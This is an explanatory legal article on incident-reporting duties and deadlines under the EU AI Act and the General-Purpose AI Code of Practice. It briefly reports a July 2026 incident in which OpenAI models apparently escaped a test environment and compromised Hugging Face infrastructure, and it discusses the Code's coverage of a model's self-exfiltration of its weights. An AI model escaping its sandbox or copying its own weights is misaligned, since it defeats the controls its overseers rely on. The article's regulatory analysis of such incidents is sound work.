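# Reporting deadlines and duties to investigate causes in EU AI incident reporting

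## The two reporting duties and when they apply

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. Most of them concern the period before a product reaches its users, when a company must assess risks, test and document. The few that concern the period afterwards include two duties to report serious incidents to a public authority, under Article 73 for high-risk AI systems and Article 55(1)(c) for the most capable general-purpose AI models.

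In July 2026 an amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the core rules for high-risk systems but did not change the start date of the rules for models. Developers of the most capable models therefore already have an enforceable duty to report, while Article 73 binds almost nobody before December 2027.

### Who reports, and to whom

Both duties fall on the provider. A provider, under the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. A company outside the EU also counts if it sells into the EU. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system and uses it on its customers is a deployer, meaning an organisation or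 person that uses an AI system under its own authority for more than private purposes.

A serious incident, under Article 3(49), is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
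- serious harm to property or the environment.

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, border control and the running of critical infrastructure. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. Article 73 does not apply to products in Section B of Annex I, which include cars and aircraft, because Article 2(2) applies only a few of the Act's provisions to them. The Omnibus moved machinery into Section B too, and the Commission must instead add requirements that reflect Article 73 to the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

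Under Article 73(1), the provider reports to the market surveillance authority of each Member State where the incident occurred. This is the national body that polices products already on sale and can order measures against them. The Omnibus added an exception in Article 75(1a) for cases where the same company or group develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it. Those reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. So do reports on high-risk systems inside the very large online platforms and search engines covered by the EU's Digital Services Act. Reports on several kinds of system built on a company's own model still go to the national authorities, including those on systems in Annex I products and critical infrastructure.

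Under this exception, the AI Office must pass the information on to the authority of the Member State where the provider or its legal representative is situated, which may not be where the harm occurred. If a company with a legal representative in Ireland reports an incident that occurred in Poland, Article 75(1a) requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but does not require it to inform the Polish one.

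Article 55(1)(c) concerns general-purpose AI models with systemic risk rather than finished systems. General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies build products on them. *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025) reports that the Commission describes models with systemic risk as having very advanced computing capabilities that could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission can designate others. Providers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report the relevant information, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

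One event can trigger both duties. Suppose a software firm builds a candidate-ranking tool on another company's systemic-risk model, and the tool rejects applicants of one ethnic origin. Once the high-risk rules apply, the software firm reports to the national authority as the tool's provider. The model's developer may also have to report to the AI Office if the model's outputs led to the discrimination. If the developer had built the ranking tool itself, both reports would go to the AI Office.

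### Where the number of days comes from

Article 73 sets time limits of two, ten or fifteen days, depending on the harm. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report "without undue delay", and the Act does not specify how many days that allows.

The deadlines for models come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted under the AI Office's direction and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and Commitment 9 sets limits of two, five, ten and fifteen days. Some summaries for companies mix these deadlines with those for high-risk systems. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, lists a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution. All three figures come from the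 Code's rules for models and appear in neither Article 73 nor Article 55.

The Code is voluntary, and signing it does not turn it into law. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that it meets its obligations until a harmonised standard exists. What a Signatory gains is an accepted way of showing compliance. Recital 41 of the Omnibus is blunt about how far this goes: codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, the legal shortcut by which a company that follows an official standard counts as compliant until someone proves otherwise. (The recital cites Article 54(2) for the right to rely on a code. That provision is about authorised representatives, so the citation looks like a slip for Article 55(2).)

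A Signatory that misses a five-day limit has therefore broken a commitment, but the Commission would still have to find a breach of Article 55 before it could punish the delay. Because there is no presumption, a Signatory that has all the facts by the third day but waits until the fifteenth to report could also, in principle, face the objection that its delay was undue. The risk is probably small, because it would be awkward for the Commission to press that objection against a company that had kept to a code the Commission itself had assessed as adequate.

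The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power under Article 56(6) to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission can therefore no longer use this power to extend the Code's deadlines to companies that have not signed it. The European Parliament and Council removed the power on the ground that approval was not strictly necessary for texts with so little legal effect.

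*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a recent answer on the European Commission's help site, states that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it, but does not name them. According to the Commission's August 2025 list, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, while xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the one that matters for incident reports. Meta had publicly refused to sign in July 2025. Companies can join later, so the list may now be incomplete.

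A provider that has not signed the Code is still bound by Article 55. It must report serious incidents without undue delay, and under Article 55(2) it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that such a provider compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warned that it might receive more requests for information than a signatory. The Code's deadlines are therefore likely to serve as a benchmark even for companies that did not sign it. A non-signatory that reports on the twentieth day has not exceeded any binding number of days, but it will need a good explanation for the time it took.

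### What applies today

The reporting duty for models, in Article 55, has applied since 2 August 2025, the date Article 113 sets for Chapter V of the Act. The Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Its powers include demanding information, requiring access to a model for evaluation, imposing fines and, as the most severe measure, ordering the model's withdrawal from the market. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and to use its formal powers only when those are not enough.

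Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, under the consolidated Article 111(3) reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Until then, a company can have a reporting duty for a newer model but not yet for an older one it still sells.

Companies have begun to use this channel. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, write that OpenAI told the AI Office about a July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They argue that the Act made this incident reportable but may not make future ones reportable.

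The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems shortly before the old date, 2 August 2026. Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the main obligations of providers and deployers, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a larger package. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the legislature separated it from the rest of the package and fast-tracked it so that the new dates would take effect before the old one. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

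Article 73 is in Chapter IX, on monitoring after sale, not in Chapter III. The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, so the general date of 2 August 2026 still applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an online copy of the provision, still gives that date. The date is formally correct, but the article may not be able to bind anyone yet.

Article 73 places duties on "providers of high-risk AI systems", but the Act's list of definitions doesn't define a high-risk system. Article 6, in Section 1 of Chapter III, sets out which systems are high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk, so Article 73 binds no one even though it is in force.

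The opposite reading has some support. The legislature could have postponed Article 73 by naming it, but did not. Recital 40 of the Omnibus justifies the delay on the grounds that technical standards are late, but companies hardly need those standards to report a death. Annex III is also specific enough for most companies to recognise that it covers them. However, the same recital cites delays in setting up the national authorities, which would have to receive the reports.

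Article 111(2) settles most of the dispute. Under it, the Regulation applies to operators of high-risk systems placed on the market before the date of application of Chapter III "only if, as from that date," the systems undergo significant changes in their design. Because this limit applies to the whole Regulation and not just Chapter III, it covers Article 73 as well. For example, a company might launch a recruitment tool in October 2026, before Chapter III begins to apply on 2 December 2027. Even if one accepts that the tool is already high-risk, its provider has no duty to report under Article 73 unless it significantly redesigns the tool on or after that date.

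The drafting leaves the exemption's cutoff date unclear because the sections of Chapter III apply from different dates. Section 4 has applied since August 2025 and Section 5 since August 2026, so a strict reader could argue that the exemption covers only systems launched before one of those dates. Recital 39 supports a later cutoff. It concerns systems on the market before "the relevant provisions" apply, and for a high-risk system those are the postponed sections. No court has yet ruled on the question.

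This exemption continues after December 2027. Under Recital 39, it depends on when the first unit was launched, so a company may keep selling units of the same type and model without the high-risk duties as long as the design stays the same. Only systems intended for use by public authorities face a final date, 2 August 2030. Article 73 will therefore apply first to new and redesigned systems, and a tool launched in 2026 and left unchanged could cause a serious incident in 2029 that its provider has no duty to report under the Act.

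Companies that test Annex III systems in real-world conditions before sale should be more careful. Article 60 allows providers to run such tests, and Article 60(7) obliges them to report serious incidents during the tests in accordance with Article 73. This duty may already apply, because Article 60 lies outside the postponed sections and identifies the systems by their place in Annex III, and the exemption for systems already on the market does not cover systems still being tested before sale. A company running such a test now could argue that nothing is "high-risk" before Article 6 applies, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument.

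### Guidance and templates

The Act and the Omnibus are regulations, so they bind companies in every Member State without national legislation. Their recitals help to interpret the articles but create no duties. The Code ranks next because following it is accepted as evidence of compliance. Commission guidance on Article 73 ranks below the Code in that no company signs up to it, but it will probably have more influence on the national authorities that have to apply the article. The Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means and doesn't have to follow the Code or the guidance.

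Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue that guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published only a draft, about eight weeks late, which it announced on 26 September 2025 in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The draft clarifies definitions, gives practical examples and explains how Article 73 relates to reporting duties in other laws. Comments closed on 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to follow and to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*).

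The European Commission does not appear to have published a final version of the incident guidance, though this is hard to confirm, and anyone with a report to file should check its website first. The consolidated text in the Commission's *Article 73*, which incorporates the Omnibus, still gives August 2025 as the deadline for this guidance, although the legislature set a new date of 2 September 2027 for separate guidance on monitoring plans. The Commission is under less pressure to finish because the high-risk rules are more than a year away.

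The draft is also out of date on when to report and, for some providers, where. Its consultation closed twelve days before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and the announcement gave August 2026 as the start date for the rules. The draft therefore does not cover the new dates or the reports that now go to the AI Office under Article 75(1a). It is still the best indication of how the Commission reads the definitions.

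The templates carry the least legal weight of these texts. Along with the guidance, the Commission published a draft form for high-risk systems. In November 2025 it published a separate form for models with systemic risk. The forms show which facts the authorities want and in what order. A provider's duty comes from the underlying article, so a company that files the right information on time in another format has a good case that it has complied.

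| Duty | Who reports | Recipient | Source of the deadline | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73, uses in Annex III | Provider of the high-risk system | National market surveillance authority; the AI Office for systems under Article 75(1) | Article 73 | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice 2 December 2027, for new or significantly changed systems |
| Article 73, products in Annex I, Section A | Provider of the high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | Article 73 | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice 2 August 2028, for new or significantly changed systems |
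| Article 55(1)(c) | Provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the Act; number of days in Commitment 9 of the Code, for Signatories | 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026; 2 August 2027 for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |

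## The two-, five-, ten- and fifteen-day deadlines

Article 73 and the Code of Practice both give providers less time to report some harms than others, and their deadlines match for most harms. The two exceptions, each found in only one of the documents, are Article 73's two-day limit for widespread infringements, which are breaches of EU law that harm people in several Member States, and the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. The table compares the limits in Article 73(2) to (4), from the European Commission's consolidated text, with those in Measure 9.3 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues.

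| | Article 73: high-risk AI systems | Measure 9.3: models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health | 15 days | 15 days |
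| Infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if widespread | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Count starts when | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the serious incident | The Signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident |
| Exceptions to the limit | None | "Save in exceptional circumstances" |

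The deadlines' different starting points can matter more than the number of days. If a model developer reads about a blackout on Monday and learns on Thursday that its model was running the control software, its deadline under the Code runs from Thursday.

### Two days: critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the assets, facilities, equipment, networks and systems that an essential service needs. The two-day limit applies only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible, and the Act defines neither word. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* of September 2025 proposes a reading of both. A disruption is serious if, for example, it might put lives or physical safety in imminent danger, if it destroys key infrastructure, or if it disrupts social and economic activities. The last example sets no minimum level of disruption, so it covers even a signalling fault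 that strands commuters for an afternoon. On this reading almost any sizeable outage is serious, and whether the two-day limit applies depends mostly on whether the disruption is irreversible.

The Commission's factors for irreversibility are much stricter:

- the operator must rebuild physical infrastructure, or has lost specialised equipment that is not readily available;
- water, soil or air is contaminated;
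- essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, are gone or corrupt and nobody can reliably restore them;
- a critical node, such as a rail junction or a power substation, is permanently out of action and would take years to repair or replace;
- a satellite is lost and its replacement would typically take years.

Some of these factors concern the service, and others concern the damage around it. A chemical spill, for example, still counts as contamination even if the water company resumes supply a day later. A provider therefore has to consider any remaining damage as well as whether the service is running again.

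Whether the two-day limit applies to an outage depends less on how long the outage lasts than on whether the disruption is irreversible. Suppose an AI system that balances load on a power grid cuts off a region for twelve hours, and the operator then restores supply with no damage to its equipment. None of the Commission's factors makes this disruption irreversible, so the two-day limit does not apply. If the outage kills someone, the provider has ten days to report it. If it only costs businesses money, the provider must decide whether the losses amount to serious harm to property, and if they do not, it may have nothing to report. A fault that burns out a substation could trigger the two-day limit if a replacement takes three years to deliver, even if engineers reroute the power within an hour.

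On the second day, nobody may know whether the substation is beyond repair. In its draft guidance, the Commission advises the provider to file an initial report in that case. This goes somewhat further than Article 73(3), which applies the two-day limit to incidents that meet the definition. An outage that may prove reversible does not yet clearly meet it. The advice is still sensible, because Article 73(5) allows an incomplete first report and a provider could otherwise use its own uncertainty to extend the shortest deadline in the Act. However, authorities will receive some reports about damage that turns out to be repairable.

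It is unclear how many high-risk systems the infrastructure deadline will cover. Under Article 73(9), a provider of an Annex III system that is already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules has to report only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. In the draft, the Commission applies this to the whole infrastructure category of Annex III (digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity) because two other EU directives already require incident reports in those sectors. If the final version keeps this reading, the deadline will not apply to most of the systems one would expect it to cover. It would still apply if, for example, an AI safety component in pressure equipment wrecked a district heating plant, because pressure equipment comes under Annex I.

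The wording of Article 73(9) gives providers less relief than that, because the relief depends on whether the provider itself is subject to the other law. A software company that sells to a grid operator may not be. The draft is also hard to reconcile with its own earlier passage, in which the Commission asks providers to treat a severe disruption reported under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, as a serious incident under the Act if it is irreversible. The Code has no comparable exemption, so a Signatory whose model contributes to the loss of a substation has two days to report in every case.

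### Two days: widespread infringement

Article 3(61) defines a widespread infringement as an act or omission that is contrary to EU law protecting individuals' interests and that meets either of two cross-border conditions. The first is that it has harmed or is likely to harm the collective interests of people who live in at least two Member States other than the one where it originated or took place, where the provider or its authorised representative is located, or, if the deployer committed the infringement, where the deployer is established. The second is that the same operator commits infringements with common features, such as the same unlawful practice, in at least three Member States at the same time.

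Only a semicolon separates the two parts of the definition, so it is unclear whether a case must satisfy one or both. A nearly identical definition in the EU's regulation on consumer protection cooperation, Regulation (EU) 2017/2394, has "or" between the parts, which suggests that one is enough.

Collective interests are interests that a group of people shares. The Commission's draft guidance gives environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions as examples. Discrimination is not among them, but the second limb lists "the same interest being infringed" as a common feature, and job applicants who share an interest in equal treatment easily fit that description.

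Both limbs of the definition of a widespread infringement include harm that is only likely. The Commission excludes much of this likely harm by requiring a widespread infringement to be a serious incident as well, since a serious incident must have led to one of the four harms. The structure of Article 73 supports this reading. Paragraph 3 sets a deadline for "the report referred to in paragraph 1", which is a report on a serious incident, and the two days run from awareness "of that incident". However, paragraph 3 also lists a widespread infringement and an infrastructure incident as alternatives, and the draft opens by saying that the duty covers serious incidents and widespread infringements. The Commission probably has the better case, because if the infringement alone were enough, providers would have to report cross-border breaches that had harmed nobody, under an article whose other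 duties all concern serious incidents.

For example, if a German company sells employers in France, Spain and Italy a recruitment tool that ranks women lower for technical jobs, it has two days to report rather than fifteen, because the same unlawful practice is occurring at the same time in three Member States. The company could object that the second limb requires "the same operator" and that many separate employers rejected the women. But the Commission wants "act or omission" to include anything causally related to the high-risk system, and on that view the common act is the company's own faulty design.

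This leaves few rights infringements under the fifteen-day limit. The Commission's draft makes an infringement reportable only if it significantly interferes with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights on a large scale. Software sold across the EU that discriminates on a large scale will often do so in several countries, and then the provider has two days to report it. The fifteen-day limit would still apply to systems whose effects stay largely within one country, such as a tool that a single national employment agency uses.

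Under the Code, the developer of a general-purpose model has fifteen days to report a rights infringement, however many countries it affects. If the German company had built its recruitment tool on another firm's model, and the model's outputs had led to the discrimination, the German company would have two days to report it and the model's developer would have fifteen.

### Five days: cybersecurity breaches

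Under Measure 9.3, a Signatory has five days to report if its model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach. The measure expressly includes cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". Weights are the numerical parameters that hold what a model has learned, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. Samwald and colleagues define exfiltration as access to, or transfer of, the weights or associated assets from their secure storage, whether by an unauthorised outsider or by the model itself. Access alone is enough, so a Signatory cannot wait for proof that an intruder downloaded anything. An attempt that the Signatory's defences stopped is a near miss under the Code, which has no deadline of its own for near misses.

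The Code does not define when a breach is "serious", and companies have already had to make that judgement. In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had not formally reported a security incident known as RubyGems to the AI Office. The article added that the Act is not entirely clear on how severe an incident must be before the reporting duty applies.

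The legal basis of the Code's five-day limit is uncertain. Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires reports only on serious incidents. A thief who copies a model's weights and does nothing with them causes none of the four harms that define a serious incident in Article 3(49), unless harm to property is read broadly. If such a breach is not a serious incident, the Act does not require the report to which the five-day limit applies.

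According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the AI Office considers that the duty to report serious incidents covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure. It includes these breaches because they may have implications for providers' obligations to assess and mitigate systemic risks (Article 55(1)(b)) and to ensure adequate cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure (Article 55(1)(d)). For other incidents, the AI Office uses the four harms in Article 3(49) and reads "AI system" as "general-purpose AI model".

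This position is defensible. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, as the Commission acknowledges in its draft guidance on Article 73, so somebody has to adapt the term before Article 55 can work for models. The purpose of the rules also supports the position. A company cannot recall stolen weights, and whoever holds them can remove the developer's safeguards. If a regulator learned of a theft only after someone had used the model to cause harm, it would have lost most of its chances to respond.

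The objection is that the AI Office adds to the definition instead of adapting it, because it keeps the four harms and then includes a fifth kind of event that requires no harm to anyone. Points (b) and (d) impose duties to mitigate and to protect, whereas the duty to report is in point (c), where the legislature tied it to serious incidents. "Possible implications" for points (b) and (d) is also a loose test. A poor result in a safety evaluation has implications for mitigating systemic risk, but nobody treats it as a serious incident.

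The Code can be read to support either view. Under its glossary, a definition in Article 3 of the Act prevails over any competing interpretation, which favours the narrow view. But Signatories also recognise in recital (i) that the Code is to be read in accordance with AI Office guidance, which favours the wide view. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

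The dispute matters little to a Signatory, because it has committed to the five-day deadline whatever Article 3(49) means. A provider that has not signed the Code could reasonably argue that it need not report a pure theft of weights, but it would have to make that argument to the body that can fine it. Many breaches will also cause one of the listed harms. The theft of users' data may infringe data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, and an attack on another company's servers may seriously harm its property. Even on the narrow reading, a provider that has not signed the Code must report such a breach without undue delay.

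Commentators also disagree about whether the duty covers breaches during tests before a model's release. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Bastians and Herbosch consider it reportable. The text of the Code favours reporting by Signatories, since Commitment 9 covers serious incidents along the entire model lifecycle, which includes development before release.

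No such rule applies to high-risk systems. If an intruder steals the weights of a credit-scoring system, the provider does not have to report the theft under Article 73 unless it leads to one of the four harms.

### Ten days for a death, fifteen for the remaining harms

Article 73 and the Code both give ten days to report a death. Under Article 73, the provider must report a death as soon as it suspects that the system caused it, but for injuries and the other fifteen-day harms it may wait until a causal link is at least reasonably likely. The Code applies one test, suspicion "with reasonable likelihood", to all its limits.

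Neither text makes clear when the ten-day period for reporting a death starts if the victim dies some time after the accident. Suppose a diagnostic system misses a condition, the patient is critically ill when the provider learns of the error, and the patient dies twelve days later. Under Article 73(4), the ten days run from when the provider becomes aware of "the serious incident". If that means the original injury, the deadline for reporting the death passed while the patient was still alive, which cannot be right. It makes more sense to count from the day the provider learns of the death, with the fifteen-day limit for the injury still running. A provider can avoid the problem by reporting the injury early and adding the death to the report if the patient later dies.

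The deadline is fifteen days for serious harm to health, non-widespread infringements of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Samwald and colleagues specify that harm to health may be mental or physical. Article 73(2) also requires the reporting period to take account of the incident's severity. An incident that leaves a patient paralysed should therefore be reported sooner than one that damages a warehouse, even though the fifteen-day limit applies to both.

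### Outer limits

The deadlines in Article 73 are maximums, and the main duty is to report immediately. For the fifteen-day harms, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The fifteen-day limit therefore matters only to a provider that is still unsure. If a provider's engineers conclude on the third day that its system injured somebody, the report is due then.

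"Immediately" remains undefined for providers. Deployers must immediately inform the provider when they identify a serious incident, which the Commission's draft guidance takes to mean within 24 hours. An authority could easily apply the same limit to a provider that has established a causal link, and a company that plans to report within a day of establishing the link is unlikely to face criticism.

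Measure 9.3 requires reports "not later than" the given day and does not contain the word "immediately", although Commitment 9, which includes the measure, repeats the Act's phrase "without undue delay". The measure's deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", an exception that Article 73 does not allow.

The Code gives no examples of such circumstances, but an attack that disables the Signatory's own communications is a plausible one. Lack of information is a weak reason for missing the deadline, because a Signatory that does not yet have some of the required facts can record that in its report. Recital (i) also requires Signatories to interpret the Code in light of its objective, the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, and a generous exception would work against that objective. A Signatory in exceptional circumstances may miss the Code's deadline, but Article 55 of the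 Act still requires it to report without undue delay.

### One event, several harms

A single failure can cause several of the listed harms. An AI system that controls a power plant might destroy a turbine, cut power to a patient's ventilator and start a fire next door. Neither Article 73 nor the Code has an express rule for this, but the wording of Article 73 suggests that the provider must meet both the infrastructure and death limits, so the shorter one governs the first report. Paragraphs 3 and 4, which set those limits, both apply "notwithstanding paragraph 2", so they override the fifteen-day limit but not each other. In this example, the provider must report what it knows by the second day, including the patient's death if it has learned of it, and can complete the report later.

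The result is the same under the Code, because each of its time limits applies separately. A Signatory whose model helped an attacker break into a hospital network has five days to report the breach. If the attack also killed a patient, the ten-day limit for reporting the death does not extend the five-day limit.

An incident can also move to a shorter limit as the provider learns more. A provider may learn on 1 March that its credit-scoring system discriminates in one country, and on 10 March that it does the same in two others. The infringement is then widespread, and the two-day limit applies. If the two days ran from 1 March, the report would be late before the provider could have known about the shorter limit, so the fair reading is that the report is due by 12 March. This is again an inference from the purpose of the rule, and a provider that reported on 2 March would not need to rely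 on it.

Under the Code, a Signatory may include similar incidents that occur within the reporting timelines in its report on the first one, provided it meets the deadlines for the first. This saves a company from filing forty reports when one fault injures forty people in a week, but read literally, the rule could delay an urgent report. If a model contributes to an injury one day and to a similar accident that kills someone the next, a joint report within the first incident's fifteen-day limit could arrive more than ten days after the death. A Signatory would be wise to report the death within ten days anyway, since the rule is meant to reduce duplicate reports. Article 73 has no equivalent rule, and a provider of a high-risk system that wants to combine reports should first ask the authority.

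### Counting the days

Suppose a provider becomes aware of an incident on Friday 14 January 2028, six weeks after the high-risk rules start to apply to Annex III uses. Counting every calendar day from Saturday, the two-, five-, ten- and fifteen-day deadlines fall on Sunday 16, Wednesday 19, Monday 24 and Saturday 29 January.

The Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71 of the Council* (1971) sets the EU's general rules for counting periods. Under Article 3, the day of the event does not count, but weekends and public holidays do. A period whose last day is a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday continues until the end of the next working day, and any period of two days or more must include at least two working days.

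The two-day period in the example covers Saturday and Sunday. The first correction moves its end to Monday 17 January. The period then includes only one working day, so the second correction moves its end to Tuesday 18 January. The end of the fifteen-day period moves from Saturday 29 to Monday 31 January.

| Limit | Plain counting | With the corrections in Regulation 1182/71 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Sunday 16 January | Tuesday 18 January |
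| 5 days (Code only) | Wednesday 19 January | Wednesday 19 January |
| 10 days | Monday 24 January | Monday 24 January |
| 15 days | Saturday 29 January | Monday 31 January |

Monday 17 January 2028 is a public holiday in the United States, but this does not give an American provider more time, because only holidays in the Member State or EU institution where the action is to take place count.

Regulation 1182/71 probably applies to Article 73, but its text leaves some doubt. It covers "acts of the Council or Commission", and the AI Act is an act of the European Parliament and the Council. The regulation's wording dates from before the Parliament passed laws jointly with the Council. According to the recitals, the Council's aim was to establish "uniform general rules" on periods and dates, and excluding most of today's EU legislation would defeat that aim.

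The Commission has treated Regulation 1182/71 as the natural choice for another law of the Parliament and the Council. Its July 2023 proposal on procedure under the General Data Protection Regulation, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 29 Beginning of time periods and definition of working day* (2023), provides that time limits under that law follow Regulation 1182/71. One could object that the proposal would not need to say this if the regulation applied anyway.

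Regulation 1182/71 itself raises a second doubt. Its Article 5 governs actions that must be taken at a specified moment, and it excludes both corrections. In the English text, it also covers actions due "within a given number of days" after an event, which sounds like a report due within two days of awareness. If Article 5 governs, the deadlines stay on 16 and 29 January. However, Article 4 uses the same phrase for laws entering into force, and a law enters into force on one fixed day. The phrase therefore probably refers to a fixed day in both articles, and Article 3, with its corrections, fits a reporting period better.

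The regulation cannot apply directly to the Code, because the Code is not an act of any EU institution. The Code's wording suggests that its deadlines run in calendar days. Samwald and colleagues write "five business days" in Measure 1.4, which deals with a different document, but only "days" in Measure 9.3. A Signatory that becomes aware of its model's part in an infrastructure incident on Friday 14 January should therefore report by Sunday 16 January.

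The provider of a high-risk system would be prudent to do the same. The corrections extend only the outer limit, so they do not allow a provider that already has to report "immediately" on Friday evening to wait until Tuesday.

### Why a death gets more time than a power failure

The Commission's draft guidance does not explain the order of the limits, but the aims it lists for reporting suggest a reason. They include an early warning system for harmful patterns and timely corrective measures by authorities. A failure of the water supply or a discriminatory system in several countries affects many people at once and may go on affecting them, so early action by an authority can prevent much of the harm, while a report of a single death can only help to prevent another. The EU's medical device rules follow the same order, with two days for a serious threat to public health and ten for a death.

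The rationale fits widespread infringements better than infrastructure. A disruption falls under the two-day limit only if it is irreversible, and by then some of the damage can't be repaired. The limit doesn't cover a long outage that engineers could still fix, even though outside help might be most useful then. A death can also reveal a wider danger than the rationale allows for. If a faulty diagnostic system kills a patient in one hospital, a hundred other hospitals may be using the same version, and ten days is long enough for another patient to die.

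Providers can give two reasons for allowing ten days to report a death but only two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. First, it often takes longer to find out why a patient died than why a substation failed, because the patient was already ill and the evidence is in medical records that the provider may not hold. Second, Article 73(4) requires a provider to report as soon as it suspects that its system caused the death, so the full ten days apply only if it does not yet suspect this. Deaths in several Member States might even fall under the two-day limit for widespread infringements, since the Commission counts public health among the collective interests that such an infringement can harm, but only if there was also an act contrary to EU law.

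The first reply is weak because a provider may file an incomplete report and investigate afterwards. The second is stronger but depends on enforcement. An authority can easily prove a missed ten-day limit from the dates, but it would need the company's internal messages to show that a provider suspected its system on the first day and waited until the tenth.

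## Initial, intermediate and final reports

A few days after a serious incident, a provider may know what happened but not why. Article 73 and the Code of Practice both allow for this by letting providers report in stages. Under Article 73, a provider that files an incomplete first report must follow it with a complete one, but only the first has a deadline. Under the Code, a Signatory files an initial report, updates it at least every four weeks and submits a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

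### The complete report under Article 73

Article 73(5) lets a provider file an incomplete initial report if it could not otherwise report in time. A deployer that has to report because it cannot reach the provider may do the same. In the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, the Commission replaces the Act's "may" with "should". An authority that follows the draft is therefore unlikely to excuse a provider that missed the deadline because it was still collecting facts.

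Neither the Act nor the draft sets a date for the complete report, though other EU laws do. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of hardware and software, requires manufacturers to file their final report on a severe security incident within one month. The provider of a high-risk AI system still cannot wait indefinitely, because Article 73(6) requires it to investigate without delay, and it would struggle to justify holding back the results. But without a fixed date, an authority that finds the complete report slow has to argue that the provider took longer than was reasonable.

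The Act does not list the contents of a complete report. The closest thing to a list is the draft form for high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). It has five parts:

- **Administrative information:** the authority, the dates, the type of report, the type of harm, contact details, and any other authority to which someone has already reported the incident.
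- **The AI system:** its name, intended purpose, software version and registration number in the EU database.
- **The incident:** what went wrong, the effects, the likely cause, the estimated number of users affected and the remedial action.
- **The provider's analysis:** preliminary findings and planned investigations in an initial or follow-up report, and possible root causes in a final one. The provider also states whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is still adequate.
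- **General comments.**

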